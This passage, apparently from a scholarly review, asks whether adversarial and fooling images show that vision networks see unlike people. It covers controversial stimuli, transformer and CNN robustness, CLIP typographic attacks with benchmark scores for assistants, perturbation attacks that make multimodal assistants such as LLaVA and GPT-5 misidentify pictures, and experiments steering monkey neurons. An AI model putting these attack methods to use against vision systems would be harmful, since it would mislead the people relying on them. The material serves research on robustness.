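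Kumar's 6 and 5, which differ in a single pixel, show that a network can be too robust. Gaziv and colleagues' results show the same for photographs. They found changes with a norm of 30 that altered most people's answers, so a network that ignored every change of that size would be less like people. Their networks had learned to resist changes with a norm of at most 10. Robustness and agreement with people can therefore improve together up to a point, after which more robustness starts to reduce agreement. No single limit on the size of changes marks that point exactly for every picture, because some pictures need a much smaller change than others before people would call them something else.

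### Setting robust networks against each other

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether people also respond to what a robust network responds to. A harder test uses *controversial stimuli*, which are images optimised so that two models give the same image different labels with high confidence. People then label each image, and at most one model's label can match a given person's. Ordinary test photographs are less useful here because two good networks give most of them the same label.

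In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) applied the method to networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues, who include Golan, report that people usually agreed with the adversarially trained network when it was paired with an ordinary one. This is further evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people. But when both networks were robust, the search often produced images that people could not recognise. With such images, it is hard to test where people draw the line between two categories, because people may think that neither fits.

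#### How the images were made

To keep their images recognisable, Reznik and colleagues did not search over the pixels. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a class into a realistic picture. Their search adjusted 128 of these numbers and two more that set the mixture of two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". It then gave the picture to two of the four robust networks in the table above and tried to lower

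−ln p₁(A | x) − ln p₂(B | x)

Here p₁(A | x) is the first network's probability for class A and p₂(B | x) is the second network's probability for class B. If both are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other only 0.1, it is 2.31, so both probabilities must be high for the search to succeed. The search ran for up to 500 rounds. In each round, the program tried 22 sets of numbers and shifted the next round towards the better ones. It did not need the networks' gradients.

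The researchers used four kinds of animal (lion, golden retriever, indigo bird and tailed frog) and four kinds of vehicle (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). These eight classes give 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of networks and three images for each combination, they had 1,008 images. All the images contained something like an object, though some were hard to describe.

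Sixty people took part, after four others were excluded for careless answers. Each person judged 168 images with no time limit, and each image was judged by ten people. They chose between the two classes used to make the image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Compared with each person's choices | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made using that network | 48.6–51.3% |
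| The majority of the nine other people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made using two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| One other person, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

#### Why the first row is close to 50%

The experiment's design fixes the average in the first row, which looks like the most damaging result. The two networks used to make an image always give opposite answers, and people must choose one of the same two labels, so each choice agrees with exactly one of the networks. Agreement therefore averages 50% for the two networks on every image, and for all four networks in the row, however closely the networks resemble people in general.

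The design does not force each network to score 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed the preferences of one of the four networks, with realistic variation between people. That network agreed with the simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of the images made using it, so the other three would have had to average about 38% to keep the average across all four at 50%. In the real experiment, no network stood out in this way, so none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

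People mostly agreed with one another about the images, which the design did not guarantee. It guaranteed only that one network would disagree with each person about each image. When people said they were certain, the majority choice of the others matched theirs about 93% of the time. So the search could find many images that people label clearly but for which a robust network prefers the other label.

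#### Networks that played no part in the search

The 17 further networks are a fairer test because they were not used in the search or in choosing the images, so the design did not fix their agreement with people. All were adversarially trained ImageNet networks from the same leaderboard, with robust accuracies of 38.8% to 61.4%. Each network agreed with people's choices between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on average. The average gap is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

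With two labels, guessing would give 50% agreement. Corrected for chance as in error consistency, average agreement is about 0.35 between a network and a person and 0.63 between two people. Pairs of the 17 networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person. So the networks did not share a single way of sorting these images that set them apart from people as a group.

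The 67.3% comes from images that the researchers selected because they divide some robust networks, so it does not estimate how often robust networks disagree with people about ordinary photographs. Such images are likely to be difficult for other networks trained on ImageNet too. ImageNet-A had a similar bias, since its photographs were chosen because one network got them wrong, and a network of another design also did badly on them. The selection did not use human errors, and images chosen to divide people would presumably make people look less consistent.

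Reznik and colleagues also did not test ordinary networks on these images, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training helped. The earlier experiments with controversial stimuli and metamers suggest that it does. But even with this training, the 17 networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

Reznik and colleagues' conclusion may not apply equally to every kind of adversarial training. All the networks in their study were trained to resist perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Gaziv and colleagues mostly used networks trained with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm. When they used networks trained with a limit on each pixel value, the perturbations were significantly less effective at moving people towards a chosen category.

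#### Robust near photographs, free elsewhere

Reznik and colleagues found no reliable relation across the 17 networks between agreement with people and either robust accuracy or accuracy on unaltered pictures. They could have missed a moderate relation with so few networks, but Feather and colleagues found much the same with metamers. A higher score on the leaderboard therefore does not guarantee a closer match to people.

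The training objective may explain this. It constrains a network's answers only for the training photographs and for images within a small distance of them, so two networks can satisfy it equally well and still divide the space between a lion and a race car in different places. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the images that even the most robust networks confidently assign to a class mostly do not match human perception. The exceptions were a few classes whose perceptual manifolds had almost as few dimensions as natural photographs.

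Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images of each class look like, as well as which label to give them. Nguyen and colleagues had proposed much the same remedy for fooling images. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers of this kind predicted people's answers to controversial stimuli better than purely discriminative ones. No one has tested whether their boundaries between ImageNet's classes would also be more human-like.

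## Whether the problem belongs to convolutional networks

Reznik and colleagues' robust networks were convolutional networks and transformers, and neither kind matched people closely, so the gap may have little to do with convolution. The famous early failures came from convolutional networks, but those networks were also deep, had learned from labelled photographs, and took thousands of numbers as input. One can test whether each of these properties matters by looking for the same failures in classifiers that lack it.

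### Classifiers without convolution or depth

Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a linear classifier, which has neither convolution nor depth, on almost every MNIST digit. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 79.3%, lower than that of their deeper maxout network. They objected that others had treated the problem as a flaw of deep networks even though linear classifiers share it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that depth could help. A given change in the pixels shifts a weighted sum by the same amount for every image, so a weighted sum that gives two images different scores can't also ignore small changes around each of them. A deep network can in principle keep its output constant near every training image and change it only between them, but ordinary training does not require this. When they included adversarial examples in the training, the maxout network's error under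 their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That attack is weak, but Mądry and colleagues later trained a network that withstood a repeated-step attack on most MNIST digits. Depth alone is therefore a poor explanation, since shallow classifiers also fail and training can reduce the failures of deep ones.

These linear results involve visible changes, however, so they are weaker evidence about the invisible ones that fool deep networks on photographs.

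Biggio and colleagues showed with a handwritten 3 that linear support vector machines fail as well. A support vector machine can also draw curved boundaries by measuring an image's similarity to certain stored training examples. A common measure of similarity is e^(−γd²), where *d* is the distance between the two images and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At a distance of 5, similarity is 0.08 if γ is 0.1 but about 0.00000000001 if γ is 1.

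Han (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, tested such machines on two collections of handwritten digits and one of emails. Reducing the smoothness of the similarity measure, within limits, made them significantly more resistant to attacks that follow the gradient. This may partly reflect a weakness of the attack. If similarity falls very steeply, the gradient is almost zero far from the stored examples and can't guide the search, even if a small damaging change exists.

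Fooling images don't depend on convolution either. Borji repeated his search for heavily altered images that keep their original label on a *multilayer perceptron*, a network in which each first-layer unit takes in every pixel, with a separate weight for each. The perceptron kept its labels for MNIST digits as reliably as the convolutional networks did for their images. LeNet, which is convolutional, also kept the original label for 95% of the digits altered using the perceptron, and the perceptron kept it for 98% of those altered using LeNet. On ImageNet photographs, however, one convolutional network kept the label for only 10% of the images made with another. Sharing a convolutional design is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing these errors. Borji thinks the altered digits keep some of the structure that defines their class, which would make the agreement on MNIST less surprising.

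### Transformers under the same training

Vision transformers provide a better test than linear classifiers because they recognise photographs as well as convolutional networks do. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported early evidence that they resisted attacks better than convolutional networks, and attributed this to their features containing less fine detail. Adding modules that helped a transformer learn low-level features made it more accurate on ordinary pictures but easier to attack.

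Much of this advantage may have come from unequal comparisons. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies often compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million adjustable numbers, with a transformer that has about 86 million. The networks had also trained for different lengths of time, on different data, and with different random alterations to the pictures. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million adjustable numbers, after training both on ImageNet for the same number of passes through the data.

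The two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered photographs. DeiT-S was more accurate against AutoAttack (22.1% versus 17.8%) when each pixel value could change by at most 0.001 of its range, but that limit is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. At the standard limit of 4 out of 255, neither network labelled any photograph correctly.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
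|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S | Ordinary | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Adversarial | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial | 66.5% | 35.5% |

After adversarial training, the transformer DeiT-S was nine points ahead of a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Each unit in the ResNet-50 replaces negative results with zero, so its response has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers usually use a smooth version of this function, called GELU. When Bai and colleagues made this one change to ResNet-50, it matched DeiT-S almost exactly.

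A second apparent advantage disappeared in a similar way. When an attacker could cover up to 10% of each photograph with four textured patches, DeiT-S classified 47.7% correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained on pictures with pieces of other pictures pasted in, among other alterations. When ResNet-50 was trained with two of the same kinds of alteration, it reached 52.4%.

*RobustART* (2021), another comparison under matched training, instead found transformers more robust to adversarial changes than convolutional networks. It also found this for MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor the transformer's method of combining patches. The disagreement may arise because giving every network the same training can favour one design. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the recipe normally used for convolutional networks, its accuracy under one attack fell by 8.4 points,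 and ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed when they used the transformer's optimiser. The small differences between designs remain uncertain, but they matter less here than the zeros in the table, because ordinary training left both networks completely open to the attack.

### Learning from captions instead of labels

All the photograph classifiers in these comparisons learned from a fixed list of labels. CLIP learned from images and their captions instead. One part of it turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a piece of text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. For an image *x* and a text *t*, the match is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

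similarity = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the most similar one. It can also score a single caption without considering any others, whereas AlexNet's confidence in one class depended on its scores for the other classes.

Salvatore and colleagues used these scores to measure CLIP's perceptual manifolds, searching from random noise as they did for ordinary classifiers. The version they tested at full size processes images with a transformer. A caption's manifold included every image whose similarity to the caption was at least 0.6. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The sampled images looked like noise. The dimension is close to that of ResNet-50's manifolds, so manifolds this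 large require neither convolution nor a fixed list of labels.

They also tried the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which describes nothing. Its manifold had statistically the same dimension as those of the meaningful captions. The dimension therefore mostly reflects how easily a search can adjust the pixels to match any text, and perhaps also the random noise from which every search began. It reveals little about how CLIP represents a bedroom.

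Salvatore and colleagues define the "cat" manifold with a threshold of 0.6 for the cosine similarity between image and caption. They set it this high to exclude images that match a caption only as well as noise does, but it also excludes typical photographs of cats. A real photograph of a cat scores only about 0.3 for a simple caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. The manifold therefore can't stand for everything CLIP would call a cat. The result is still striking, because a vast number of noise-like images match the caption far better than real photographs do, and rejecting images with low scores would not exclude them.

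### Reading the label instead of looking at the object

Learning from captions also introduced a failure that AlexNet did not have. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP would classify an object as whatever was handwritten on a label attached to it. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. The label is plainly visible and takes no computation to make, so it is not an adversarial perturbation.

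Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SCAM*, a collection of 1,162 photographs. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The models had to choose between the object and the word. As a control, the researchers covered the writing with the note's colour.

| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
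|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional, OpenAI's training data | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP, large transformer, OpenAI's training data | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP, same transformer, CommonPool data | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The first two models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they chose the written word more often than the object. Across 99 models of CLIP's type, the written word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The convolutional and transformer versions trained on OpenAI's data did about equally badly, while the same transformer trained on different data did much better. The training data therefore seem to matter more than convolution.

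*Dyslexify* (2025) links the habit to learning from text, which is plausible because a caption often repeats words that appear in the picture. Researchers have traced the habit to particular components in the later layers of transformer versions of CLIP. *Dyslexify* describes a way to suppress these components without retraining the model, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to find them without labelled examples. CLIP's reading of words therefore seems at least partly separable from its recognition of objects.

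The LLaVA results support the same conclusion. LLaVA is an assistant that joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model. The encoder used here scored only 33.9% on its own, but the largest LLaVA model chose the object 84.9% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore contain much information about the object that CLIP's simple comparison with captions doesn't use. Like the preference for texture, this failure concerns how much weight a model gives to a cue that people can also see.

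### Assistants that answer in words

A multimodal assistant can describe a picture freely or say that it recognises nothing, so some objections to tests with a fixed list of labels do not apply to it. Such systems are still vulnerable to small perturbations. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5 on four sets of questions about pictures. When pixel values were changed by up to 8 out of 255, its average accuracy fell from 54.6% to 12.5% under one attack and to zero under a stronger one.

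Replacing the image encoder with one adversarially trained on images and captions raised the assistant's accuracy under the stronger attack to 25.9%, and it answered 51.9% of the questions correctly on unaltered pictures. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary encoder and adversarially trained the rest of the assistant, accuracy under that attack stayed at zero and accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped to 36.5%. The main weakness therefore lies in the image encoder, and adding a language model afterwards does not fix it.

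LLaVA-1.5 is an old, open model, and the attacker had full access to it. There is less evidence about recent commercial assistants. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified altered pictures, for example by calling a panda a dog, even though the attacker could not inspect the systems' inner workings. These examples show that the failure persists, but not how often it occurs, because they are a few successes chosen for display.

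No one seems to have published a test of recent assistants on the kind of computed static that fooled AlexNet. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary photographs that researchers progressively degraded. In one example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), Claude correctly identified the location of a bridge in Kyoto with 90% stated confidence. Its confidence fell to 70% as the blur increased, but under heavier blur it named Lake Como with 75% confidence. In another example, GPT-4V eventually declined to answer and described the picture as coloured noise. These two cases show only that assistants can decline but do not always do so. A search designed to find images that keep an assistant from declining would be a much harder test.

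### How much convolution explains

Sensitivity to small shifts is the clearest failure that comes from the design of convolutional networks, because subsampling makes their output depend on an object's position. However, one-pixel shifts also changed some of the labels from DINOv2, a vision transformer, so the failure is not unique to convolutional networks.

Design may also affect performance on naturally hard pictures. With each network's usual training recipe, the transformer DeiT-S scored 9.0 points higher than the convolutional ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and 4.7 points higher on pictures repainted to remove their original texture. Bai and colleagues concluded that most of this advantage came from the transformer's design. However, *RobustART* found transformers less robust to natural noise than convolutional networks under matched training, so which design does better, and by how much,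 may depend on the kind of picture.

Adversarial and fooling images also affect classifiers without convolution or depth, and models that learned from captions instead of a list of labels, so their cause is much broader than convolution. Having many inputs makes it easier for small changes to add up, but this can't be the whole cause. Adversarially trained networks take in just as many pixels and resist small changes far better, and Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier that had no adversarial examples.

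The vulnerable systems were all trained to produce correct answers or matches on ordinary examples, which leaves their behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained. The original claim was therefore too narrow in blaming convolutional networks, although extending it to every learned classifier would go too far. If AlexNet's strange errors show that it sees unlike people, the same argument applies equally to an ordinary vision transformer and to CLIP.

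## Whether different errors show different seeing

The argument from strange errors depends on its fourth premise, that two observers who see alike respond alike to the same images. But their responses may differ for reasons other than recognition. An eye may be unable to register a change, the task may restrict the possible answers, or someone may have designed the image to fool only one of the observers.

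### Ability and its display

Firestone, Zhou's co-author on the label-guessing experiments, borrows a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). *Competence* is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and *performance* is what it does when it uses that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

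Psychologists rely on this distinction when they study infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Working around a physical limit can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak.

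Firestone sets out three conditions for a fair comparison between people and machines, each with a case in which meeting it changed the apparent result:

- *Put human limits on the machine.* Elsayed and colleagues added a model of the retina to their networks, and the resulting perturbations affected people too.
- *Put the machine's limits on people.* Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the network's labels, and their answers agreed with the network's more often than chance.
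- *Give each a task that suits it.* People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks declined gradually on the same patches, but researchers had chosen those patches for people. When another group chose patches for the network, its accuracy collapsed too.

These cases differ in strength. Firestone writes that people classify the altered cat as a dog when they see it briefly, but the alteration raised their error rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points. He also cites the networks that began to classify by shape after Geirhos and colleagues trained them on repainted pictures, and concludes that networks could use shape all along but did not need to. But retraining changes a network's weights. Firestone himself says that an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge,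 and teaching that person Mandarin would not prove that they had it before. The result with repainted pictures shows that a convolutional network can learn to rely on shape, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50 can already do so.

CLIP is a better example of hidden competence. Researchers suppressed a few of its components, without retraining, and made the model less likely to classify an object by a written label instead of the object's appearance.

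The distinction does not excuse every failure, and Firestone gives an example. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Blurring the pictures for people would not close that gap, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability, though the result does not extend to every later design.

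Firestone's argument weakens the step from different answers, errors or boundaries to different features. It leaves the differences in behaviour as they are.

### A fair test for one altered photograph

A network labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. If the change moves a pixel value from 100 to 100.4, saving the picture rounds the value back to 100. A person looking at the saved picture then sees a different picture from the one the network received, so their different answers are no evidence of how either recognises a panda.

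An attacker can avoid this problem by changing each value by two whole steps. The screen then shows the change, though the eye may blur much of it away. Veerabadran and colleagues found that changes of this size shifted people's choices very slightly, so at least some of the signal reaches the brain. Nobody knows how much the eye removes and how much the brain receives but ignores.

Restricting people to the network's 1,000 labels makes little difference here, because "giant panda" is on the list and people would choose it. A fooling image is different, since it may fit none of the labels. Firestone also suggests comparing ranked lists of answers instead of single labels, but "panda" would still come first on a person's list.

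The remaining condition is harder to meet. The attacker computed the perturbation for a network, so an equivalent test of a person would use a perturbation computed for that person's brain.

### Attacking neurons without their gradients

An attacker can use a network's gradients to design images that fool it, but has no such access to a brain. Most experiments therefore compare a network under direct attack with people shown images designed to fool something else. As Reznik and colleagues point out, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each biological visual system may have its own weak points, which stay hidden because nobody can target an individual observer.

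In earlier notes, Shalizi proposed searching for images that excite face cells in monkeys. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used an ordinary network to design images that would alter neural and behavioural responses in primates, but the changes to the images were large enough to see. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues studied much smaller changes.

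Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's *inferior temporal cortex*, or IT, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Each site usually picks up several neighbouring neurons. The researchers measured a site's sensitivity at a picture *x* as

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here *r* is the site's firing rate and ε is the perturbation budget. They averaged this measure over many pictures, then divided the average by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures so they could compare neurons with the units of a network.

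The researchers modeled the neurons with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had one output for each recording site, and used its gradients to find perturbations. The monkey then saw the ordinary and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each. After each session, the researchers retrained the model on the recorded responses and computed new perturbations for the next day. At the smallest perturbation budget, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

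The units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but the sites were slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. A perturbation with an L2 norm of about 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to pictures from its most preferred one. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size moves each pixel value by about 2.6 steps out of 255. At a norm of 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the preferred category, although they usually did not look like that category.

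In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two pictures shown one after the other were identical. The monkey's neurons had responded to perturbations with a norm of 1, but for perturbations of that size people were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

The comparison covers only one monkey and 21 sites. Guo and colleagues could use exact gradients to attack the networks but only approximate ones to attack the neurons, so the neurons are at least as sensitive as measured. A more exact attack on the neurons could therefore narrow the tenfold gap with ordinary networks, but it could not make the neurons look more robust than the adversarially trained units. Because the study measured internal responses rather than labels, it bears on whether observers use the same features, but equal sensitivity does not mean that neurons and units respond to the same patterns.

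### Steering chosen neurons

Later experiments tried to produce particular patterns of neural activity. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* describes six experiments with three macaques. On one day the researchers recorded the responses of about ten IT sites to natural images, and overnight they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses. They used the fitted network to alter new pictures so that activity would move in a chosen direction and otherwise change as little as possible. The next day they showed the monkeys the original and altered pictures.

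In one experiment, the researchers tried to excite one of seven neural sites without affecting the other six. Average firing at the three sites they targeted rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, where a site's normal range spans about four. In four experiments with more complicated targets, activity moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, roughly two and a half times the unintended change. The network consistently predicted larger effects than the researchers measured, so it was an imperfect model of the neurons.

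The researchers thought the altered pictures looked almost unchanged, but they did not test whether the monkeys or other people could see the difference. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they also did not limit how much the pixels could change. The experiments are strong evidence that pictures viewed normally can change the activity of small sets of neurons, but weaker evidence that the changes to the pictures are invisible.

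### Why a fragile neuron need not mean a fragile percept

Recognition probably depends on many neurons together, which would explain why people go on seeing a dog when single neurons are easily disturbed. Suppose a decision follows the average activity of 100 neurons. An attack that moves one of them by 5 standard deviations moves the average by only 0.05 of a single neuron's standard deviation. To change the decision, the attacker has to push many neurons the same way at once. This requires a different search from the one for disturbing a single neuron, and may require a larger change to the picture. The steering experiments recorded about ten sites at a time from a region with roughly 10 million neurons.

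Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems stable when neurons are fragile. The brain may correct the errors, either in IT or in a later area, or perception may be less robust than it appears and nobody has attacked it well enough. Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiment supports the second explanation for larger image changes, since changes with a norm of 30 altered most people's answers. For smaller changes, the researchers who steered the monkeys' neurons suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept.

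Random variation in neural responses may also help. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding such variation to networks makes them harder to fool. Their internal responses to a picture and to its perturbed version then overlap, so later stages are less likely to treat the two differently. The networks also lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

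Activity in these areas may still affect behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes changing primates' behaviour by stimulating the brain directly. The monkey recordings weaken the third premise only in part. They show that computed changes too small for people to notice can strongly affect neurons like those people use for recognition, but nobody has shown that such changes make a monkey or a person misidentify the object.

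### Predicting a brain and working like one

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue against inferring from results like those of the steering experiments that robust networks work as the visual cortex does. A network may predict human answers or brain signals well on a set of photographs and still share little with human vision, because many properties of photographs vary together. For example, animals tend to have both fur and a certain outline, so a network that measures the fur can still predict the response of a neuron that responds to the outline. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models with experiments that separate such properties, as psychologists do, and they argue that networks explain very few findings from such experiments.

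Firestone warns against inferring different abilities from different behaviour, and Bowers and colleagues warn against inferring shared mechanisms from similar behaviour. These warnings are compatible, and both imply that whether people and networks agree on a fixed set of pictures is weak evidence of which features either uses.

Recordings from monkeys support what Bowers and colleagues say about prediction. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one predicted the responses of face-selective sites in two macaques about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, meant to lower or raise a site's firing by set amounts. They tested five sites in each monkey.

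| Network used to alter the photographs | Correlation between intended and actual firing, first monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

The robust network's pictures seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. Wang (2025), in a conference abstract listed as *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extended the comparison to five macaques and ten networks. Most networks other than AlexNet predicted the neurons' responses about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones, both convolutional networks and transformers, consistently controlled them.

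*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict a neuron's responses well but be poor at controlling them. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's features to a neuron's responses. Natural pictures vary little in some of those features, especially fine detail, so the data hardly constrain their weights.

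Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature *c*, but the model fitted to it computes *c* + 5*f*, where *f* is a fine feature. Over natural pictures, *c* has a standard deviation of 1 and *f* has one of 0.01, and the two vary independently. The 5*f* term adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.999. But an attacker who wants to raise the model's output with the smallest total change to the features will change *f* five times as much as *c*. A change of total length 1 then raises the model's prediction by 5.1 and the neuron's response by 0.2.

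Brain scans support a similar conclusion. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ones to scans of four people viewing the same 1,000 pictures. The models predicted the scans almost equally well. But tiny changes to a picture sharply altered the ordinary models' predictions, and changes that had this effect on one model often did not have it on others. At least some of these models must therefore depend on patterns that the brain does not use. The researchers did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures.

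*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published replies alongside Bowers and colleagues' paper. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that a failed experiment counts against the network tested, not against every model of vision built from such networks. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defended models that compute predictions directly from images and called for a common scheme to evaluate them. The control experiments partly satisfy both sides, because they use networks as models of vision but also manipulate pictures to distinguish hypotheses that prediction alone could not separate.

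Controlling a neuron does not prove that a model shares the brain's mechanisms, because the model can change the neuron's response in the intended direction near a few photographs and be wrong elsewhere. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared neural activity in two macaques with the internal responses of networks, picture by picture. The monkeys' responses were highly consistent with each other, but the networks' responses diverged from them. This need not conflict with the steering results, since steering concerns shared features and this comparison is closer to the question of shared errors.

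### Patterns that may be artefacts

Even if people and networks use different features, the network's features are not necessarily mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues showed that some non-robust features predict the labels of new photographs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that such features may be *artefacts*, by-products of how a system processes its input.

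The same photograph of a lens flare, for example, can mislead one person and inform another. Light reflecting inside the camera's lens leaves bright spots in the picture that correspond to no object in the scene. Someone might mistake a spot for a flying object, but a person who understands the optics can use the spots to work out where the light source is, even if it lies just outside the frame.

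Likewise, a non-robust feature might correspond to nothing in a frog but still carry information about whether the picture shows one. Researchers would need to understand how the network's processing produces the feature to learn what it indicates and when it will mislead. Buckner's proposal therefore adds a third possibility, besides the feature being a meaningless bug or a real property of frogs.

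Networks of different designs can learn from the same perturbations, so such artefacts cannot come only from a quirk of one design. Li and colleagues found that these patterns were much less useful to networks that learned without labels, which suggests that the training task matters. How photographs are processed before they reach a network could also contribute.

Buckner concedes that people and networks use different features, but he disputes the claim that the network's features are worthless because people cannot interpret them. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019), he also warns against measuring machines by an inflated idea of human ability. People also rely on cues that usually work but sometimes mislead them.

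### Illusions as people's own adversarial images

In a well-known visual illusion by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, two squares of a chequerboard are exactly the same grey, but the one in a cylinder's shadow looks much lighter. The visual system apparently allows for the shadow, which helps people judge the colour of real surfaces. Adelson arranged the picture so that this adjustment makes people misjudge the printed grey. An attacker similarly misleads a network by reversing a non-robust feature that normally helps it classify images.

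The chequerboard illusion differs from adversarial perturbations in important ways. People can see everything in the picture that causes the error, and they can discover the error by covering the surroundings. The illusion changes how light a square looks, but people still see it as a square. An adversarial perturbation usually changes the network's label for the object, through details that people hardly notice.

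The standard of correctness also differs. A light meter can show that people are wrong about the two greys, but the correct label for an adversarial example is the one people still give, so by definition people as a group cannot be fooled. To test whether people have adversarial images of their own, researchers need another standard, such as the label the same people give after a longer look. By that standard, the extra errors that Elsayed and colleagues found with brief viewing count, but they were few and the changes to the images were visible. Gaziv and colleagues' larger perturbations do not clearly count, because people kept giving the new label when they had more time.

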